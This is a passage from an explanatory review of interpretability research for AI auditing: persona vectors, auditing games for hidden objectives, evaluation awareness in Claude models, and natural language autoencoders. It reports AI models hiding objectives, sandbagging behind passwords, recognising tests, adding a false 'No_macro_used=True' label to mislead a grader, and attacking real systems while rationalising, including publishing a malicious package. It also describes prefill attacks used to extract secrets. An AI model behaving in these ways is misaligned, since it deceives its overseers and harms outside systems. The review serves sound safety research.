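The small number ε keeps the score from becoming huge when the aligned model's loss is near zero. This method uses the probabilities models assign to text and needs no persona vector. The interventions on activations are therefore good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence of a practical payoff.

### How early do persona vectors form?

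The persona explanation assumes these characters exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably follow instructions, so they replaced the instruction "be evil" with a description of a character called Alex and had the model continue stories about him.

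Researchers could extract working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors might have formed even earlier, since the method only works once a model writes coherent text. They changed considerably afterwards, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These early vectors could still steer the finished model, even after it had been trained to be a helpful assistant. The results were qualitatively similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

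If later training had created the evil persona or replaced the original representation, the early vectors should not have worked on the finished model. The result supports the claim that fine-tuning draws on something already there, but it does not predict which datasets will activate that representation. The traits also varied, with the evil vector reaching its full effect early and the humour vector barely working by the end of pretraining.

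### A rule that uses only behaviour

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ignored the model's internals and looked for a pattern in its outputs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, they fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. The training settings varied widely. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to one line:

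Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose earlier experiments on medical and home-repair advice gave α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. If a new model gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which converts back to a predicted rate of 54% for unsafe repair advice. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted repair rate is 31%.

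To test the rule on models it had not seen, the researchers fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average:

| Trait | Tests | Median R² | Tests with negative R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 percentage points |
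| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 percentage points |

The predictions for sycophancy had a higher R² but were not much more precise, since the typical errors were almost the same. Predictions failed mainly where a model's behaviour varied little. For example, unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medical questions much less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39–0.66.

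"Unsafe" is also a broader category here than in the original work on emergent misalignment. Of the 547,156 answers, GPT-4o labelled 25.4% unsafe using the researchers' main criteria, while 4.3% counted as misaligned under the criteria of Betley and colleagues. The line still appeared under the stricter criteria, but most of the behaviour it predicts is bad advice rather than open malice.

The rule also led to a practical finding. Changing the amount of training or penalising large weights mostly moved a model along the line, so unsafe behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers changed the line itself. Among matched pairs in which both models were unsafe at least half the time in the training subject, training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour in new subjects by a median of 28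 percentage points.

Steering experiments would not have led to the same advice, because the layers where steering had the strongest effect were a poor guide to which layers to train. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering caused the most unsafe behaviour in the middle layers, and the depth at which it was applied had no consistent effect on how far the behaviour spread.

The rule has limited use as a forecast because it needs both the model's rate in the training subject after fine-tuning and a line already fitted for the same two subjects. By then, a developer could often just test the fine-tuned model on the new subject. Projection difference, by contrast, can screen a dataset before anyone trains on it.

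### Forecasts from reading the data

Screening in advance does not necessarily require activations either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure, such as deception. They tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets held out from the forecasters' training.

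Their best method has a language model read the dataset and rate how consistently the data encourages the failure in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability of the failure from these ratings, how often the failure occurred in earlier experiments, and how often the target model shows it before fine-tuning.

The method scored 0.801 on AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a random case in which the failure increased above a random case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models asked to forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448. These are genuine forecasts, but the benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions. Filtering real training data with the method usually improved the models'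 scores on those questions, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversations.

The approaches therefore differ both in when they give an answer and in what they need:

| Approach | When it gives an answer | Uses the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature | After fine-tuning | Yes |
| Projection difference | Before fine-tuning | Yes |
| Probit line | After fine-tuning | No |
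| Reading the data | Before fine-tuning | No |

The two methods that work before fine-tuning have not been compared directly on this benchmark. One of the five test models, GPT-4.1, is proprietary, so Chen and colleagues could not obtain its activations. They mention two other recent projects that use model internals before training, one that represents a dataset by its average activations and another that uses probes and SAEs to shape what the model learns.

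Even if activations improved the forecasts, named features might not be necessary. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) bases its predictions of alignment scores on activations along 150 random directions, which have no interpretation. A fair test of persona vectors would compare their forecasts with those from random directions and from a careful reading of the data, on the same models and datasets.

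## Can auditors find a hidden objective by looking inside a model?

Developers who fine-tune a model know what is in the training data and want to predict how the model will behave. Auditors often start with a finished model and need to work out what it learned. The hardest case is a model that pursues an objective its developers never intended and denies having it when asked.

Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find a hidden objective by looking inside a model. One team trains a model organism, which is a model with a deliberate flaw, and another team must name the flaw without being told what it is. A correct answer is therefore a novel prediction, and a risky one, because the first team could have chosen many other flaws. Researchers can also measure practical payoff by comparing auditors who can use the model's internals with auditors who can't.

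### The first blind game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit biases that reward models supposedly have. A reward model scores answers during training, and the scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not this helped the user. As a result, the model recommended bottled water too often, for example. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective.

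Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active. But the SAE was only one of several techniques in the auditing game, so this doesn't prove that the teams needed it.

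Other techniques required no access to activations. Marks and colleagues introduced user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. They suspected that a model learns to conceal its objective only when it writes as the assistant. They also had the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent replaces the human auditors, and researchers can restart it as often as they like. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

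The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This gain was modest, because if runs were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the agents missed the same things or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

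Anthropic describes interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, as key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The internal evidence gave the agent a lead, but a habit of recommending bottled water is not yet an objective. Semantic search looks for the source of such habits in the training data, without examining the model. An outside auditor may not have that data, so the agent's success rate is little evidence of what such an auditor could achieve with interpretability alone.

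The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate might be lower on a new model. A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

### Secrets that models refuse to reveal

One hidden objective is too few to compare tools. In an early test, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Both black-box and interpretability methods recovered the word. The same researchers then compared these methods on three kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025):

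| Model | What it keeps secret | How it uses the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gives advice that suits that gender |

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, saw one exchange with the model and the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. Because hundreds of SAE features can be active at once, the researchers gave it only those with the highest scores:

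score = average activation × log(1 ÷ share of tokens on which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 that fires on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8. One with an average activation of 5 that fires on half of all tokens scores only 3.5, because a feature that is active almost everywhere reveals little about a particular model.

When the models answered ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers extracted the same information from the original models, before the secret training. This information did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools therefore probably detected something the training had added.

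Black-box methods did better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This method and user persona sampling both succeeded over 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender models, though guessing would give 50% for gender. The internal tools also beat the baseline on these two models, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be present in the activations. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked directly.

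These tests allowed only one exchange. An auditor who could hold a longer conversation might have found the secrets without special tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways. One behaviour is flattering every user, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each model either on documents that describe its behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it.

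The researchers then used adversarial training to stop the models from confessing. An automated system searched for prompts that made the models confess, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. Half of the 56 models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned from the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and confessed less often as a result.

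The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
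| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

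How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The next table gives the average effect of five such tools: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
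|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitates rewritten answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitates rewritten answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also learns from confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also learns from confessions | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 is close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor result. The other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average, still far less than the 16 to 23 points that the best black-box tools added.

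However, the comparison was not quite even, because the best black-box tools could take a hint from the agent and generate new prompts to follow it up. The tools for SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles returned results for the same 50 prompts every time, so the agent couldn't use them to pursue a suspicion. More flexible versions of these tools might do better.

Individual cases show why an average can mislead. Some models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. By chatting with one such model, which was trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback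 to Anthropic's researchers. With user persona sampling using generated prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Why useful evidence may not help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

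Agents never used raw text completion, a good tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. Other tools distracted them. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to flaws the models did not have, and agents wasted time on these false leads.

Even relevant evidence might not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew about the cheating would easily see the connection. Hindsight makes post-hoc explanations look convincing in the same way, so a tool's accuracy on a known flaw overstates its value to someone looking for an unknown one.

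The gap may be smaller for an agent more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. It also affected black-box tools, so it is not specific to interpretability.

### When some of the models are innocent

The auditors in these games knew that every model had a hidden flaw. In practice, an auditor also has to recognise a model without one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore mixed benign models with models that deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. They gave the benign models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

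The auditors could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Probes for deception correctly raised suspicion about one of the underperforming models, but the benign models' odd habits also set them off. These false alarms would not have come to light if the game had included no benign models.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a better result. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which makes this a much easier test than the original game.

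### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that a short burst of training on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A flaw that develops throughout ordinary training might be harder to detect. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an early draft, when they trained the Taboo and user-gender models without unrelated conversations and the internal tools worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models. They later added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one.

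Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same harmless quirks in small models in seven ways. The quirks included a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model just because its quirk was stronger.

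Internal tools still found quirks much more easily under some training methods than others. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages, instead of adding it afterwards. Activation oracles and steering usually had their worst or second-worst results on these models. Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable way to hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

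The researchers also trained new "student" models on answers written by models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in only 16.3% of tests on the students, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. One possible reason is that the original training data was written in an unnatural style. The students learned from ordinary answers, so they may have picked up the quirk without traces of that style.

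Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model's activations with those of the original model, which auditors of a frontier model often don't have. The experiments show that a success rate from one training method may not apply to another. But they used harmless quirks in models with about one billion parameters, so they don't show how much harder it would be to find a dangerous objective in a large model.

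Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that each showed a quirk in about 71% of tests. One could still chat normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk more often for the first. Across 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), though differences in their quirks and training may explain part of this.

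The same problem affected models from Pando, the benchmark of hidden decision rules. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so the damage may partly explain its poor results on Pando.

To limit such damage, they suggest averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

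new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it is the original model again. A value in between can preserve most of the behaviour while restoring some of what the training damaged.

### Getting a known answer without planting a flaw

Researchers plant flaws despite these problems because they need to know the right answer. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the audit failed. These problems are a good reason to vary how researchers plant flaws and to distrust any single success rate, but they don't make the games useless.

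*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get known answers about behaviour that nobody planted. An AI agent looks for surprising responses, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

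The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, use activation oracles, SAEs or natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. All three tools had helped in games with planted flaws. Here, none made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models the researchers tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies.

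This is some evidence that success on planted flaws does not carry over to natural behaviour, but the task was also different. In an auditing game, a tool only has to suggest what to investigate, and the auditor can then question the model. Karvonen and colleagues told the agent which behaviour and which possible cause to consider, and did not let it run experiments. The agent needed evidence that the possible cause produced the behaviour, and the tools rarely provided any. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

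## What has interpretability revealed about released frontier models?

Researchers could check their findings about the models in AuditBench against known flaws, but they need other evidence to confirm a finding about a released model.

Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. Interpretability researchers try to detect this recognition when a model does not state it.

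### How to infer a belief that a model does not state

If a feature for fake content activates while a model reads some emails, the model may have recognised a test, or the feature may only be responding to an implausible company name. Researchers can make the emails more realistic and check whether the activation falls, or suppress the feature and check whether the model behaves differently. Agreement between separate tools also helps, although tools that read the same activations can be wrong in the same way. The best support comes from outside the model. For example, if the internal evidence suggests an error in the training data, researchers can look for that error.

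These tests require only that a model represent its situation in a way that influences its behavior, not that it believe things as people do.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish a system card to report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers had a particular reason to look inside this model, which never took a misaligned action on 100 "honeypots" (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) but wrote over 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test.

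The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On several tests for misalignment, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most.
2. They chose four of the features that had risen, six other SAE features and four directions from pairs of prompts. One pair described the assistant as undergoing testing and as having a conversation with a user.
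3. They suppressed each of these 14 directions in turn while the model responded to the scenarios.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten random SAE features.

| Test | Unchanged model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unchanged model | Highest rate with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

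Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often on the honeypots. Most directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. The random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the network alone does not explain the effect. But the researchers matched the strength of this control only to the SAE features, so it is less informative about the four directions from prompts.

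The researchers also could not rule out that some directions combined test recognition with ethical behaviour. Suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning as well. In one scenario, the model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes before such an action. In another, with the feature for fake content suppressed, it trained a system on private user data marked "DO NOT USE" and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

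A further test used 1,000 responses from the early version of the model, with no features suppressed. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activations predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Test recognition therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour. Even with the features suppressed, the final model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

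Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* suggested that the model had learned to recognise set-ups and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. The system card offers a less worrying possibility, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic chose to release the model under its ASL-3 safety standard based on the model's capabilities. The internal evidence instead led it to call for more realistic tests and to recommend internal audits as a standard part of pre-release testing. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, according to a system card passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic did not trust the results because the model often wrote that it recognised the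 tests, so reading the output was enough to justify withholding them.

In a later system card, Anthropic repeats the suppression experiments and monitors features in cases where a model left out concerning information. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

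### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE gives researchers a list of features that they still have to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under study:

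1. *Describe the activation.* The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. *Rebuild it.* The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an activation ĥ.
3. *Compare the two.* Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns to get closer to h from the text it receives. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

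loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the study explained 60–80%.

This loss doesn't reward readable or true text, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage, and first trained both copies on its summaries. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

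### Test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one response, the model declined and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

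To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the NLA's description at each one. They counted a response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Measured recognition exceeded 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated that it recognised a test. Stated recognition exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenarios.

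The rule makes false alarms a concern, because if the checker wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the rule flagged under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai, compared with 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is less worrying because a description could count as aware for noting that a problem fits the benchmark's format, and recognising a public benchmark is different from suspecting a safety test.

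In one further check, the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measurement moved as expected in all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker support than it appears if the NLA simply read back the direction they had added. In another check, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about an unknown chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

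These checks support comparisons between conditions but not the exact percentages. In the blackmail scenarios, the NLA detected recognition of a test less often than the model stated it. The randomly chosen tokens often missed the passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not always mention one. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards whether the scenario was a test, might detect the same recognition. They prefer NLAs partly because a deceptive model might lie when asked.

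### Findings that researchers could check elsewhere

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

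This is the most convincing result of the audit, because the researchers confirmed the prediction without relying on the NLA. However, the prediction was not very risky, because developers who see a model answer English questions in Russian already have a reason to check for mismatched training data.

NLAs also helped to explain a false report about a tool. Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but it gave the user the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, which is some evidence against planned deception. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also found the earlier calculation, and showed that it affected the answer more than the tool's output did.

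In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt described a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector:

v = rebuilt activation from edited text − rebuilt activation from original text

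Steering with v produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to produce odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a more troubling case that is harder to verify. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its code. According to NLA descriptions, this was a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The false label is suspicious even without these descriptions, which add an explanation of the model's motive that nobody can check directly.

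### A return to the first auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from the first blind auditing game. The model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models. AI agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found the objective in 12–15% of runs, according to Anthropic's summary. Without an NLA, they found it in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training data did not contain the documents that had taught the model about these biases.

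The success rate is still low, and the researchers had an advantage that ordinary auditors lack, because they trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer did not mention reward models, though they often described the model's individual biases. An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data, but it did not help those that could search only the pretraining documents, because a simple search often found the relevant ones almost immediately.

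### Can the text invent a belief?

The main objection to NLAs is that their descriptions contain many false statements. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was right about a passage's general themes 64% of the time, but about specific details only 24%. Further training did not reduce the share of false claims.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, suggests one reason. In an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of specific details were false, yet the reconstructor relied on them. If the verbalizer writes "James" when the passage says "Mike", the reconstructor can still learn what kind of activation "James" indicates. The post proposes also rewarding the verbalizer for correct details. It covers one main model and checks only for exact matches, but its result fits Anthropic's finding that reconstruction can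 improve while the error rate stays the same.

Researchers can catch a wrong name by reading the original passage, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects this way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer from an activation about a strange scenario that a model would find it suspicious, even if this one did not. Themes that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for these and confirm them with other methods. Recurrence is weaker evidence if the verbalizer makes the same inference at each token.

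### Did internal evidence change the diagnosis of the 2026 incidents?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated.

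In a later assessment that added a fourth incident, Anthropic reached a harsher conclusion. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that would stop it, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Most of the evidence for the new diagnosis came from the model's outputs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package, this time giving it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real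 far more often, but it continued with the attack about as often as before.

Internal evidence pointed in the same direction but was much weaker:

| Measurement in Mythos 5 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NLA suggests the environment is real while the model calls it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| Activations resemble those before words such as "perhaps" | 11.6% of tokens | 8.2% in matched text |
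| NLA repeatedly suggests rationalisation in answers that deny harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |

The second measurement used the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented. An NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" might also summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated.

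A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, provided a control. Using NLAs, Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued with the task anyway. It found none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its interpretability results. The internal evidence made the new diagnosis slightly more credible but was not the main reason for the change.

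### What have outsiders checked?

Anthropic has not released the weights of these Claude models, so other researchers cannot repeat the suppression experiments or run their own NLAs on them. Independent evidence mostly concerns behaviour, and neither of the following examples confirms an account of what happened inside a model. Fortune (2025) reports that two outside organisations also commented on Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

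The NLA method is easier to examine, because Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models. The LessWrong post also reports tests of some of these NLAs, whose reconstructors relied even more heavily on false details. For the incidents, Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so others can reanalyse the model's words but not its activations. It also agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to staff and a wider set of transcripts for an independent investigation.

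## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods?

In several of the audits above, researchers used internal tools alongside simpler methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, and the simpler evidence often carried more weight. To judge whether an interpretability tool is worth using, a developer needs to know what it adds:

payoff = best result with the tool − best result without it

Suppose a monitor built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a simpler classifier catches the same 90 and two more. The monitor then adds nothing to what the classifier catches. The comparison is fair only if researchers tune both methods equally hard and give them the same data.

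Some simple alternatives, such as prompting, use only a model's inputs and outputs. Linear probes and steering vectors use activations but don't require breaking the network down into features or circuits first. An SAE can therefore perform worse than a simpler method even when looking inside the model is worthwhile.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Fact editing looked like an early case in which understanding a model led to control over it. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for stored facts with a kind of activation patching called causal tracing:

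1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Restore the saved activations at one place at a time, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

If the noise lowers the probability from 80% to 10% and restoring one activation raises it to 50%, the tracing effect there is 40 percentage points. Meng and colleagues found strong effects in middle-layer MLPs. They then built an editing method, ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such MLP. Its success seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts, much as Hacking took successful manipulation of electrons as evidence that they exist.

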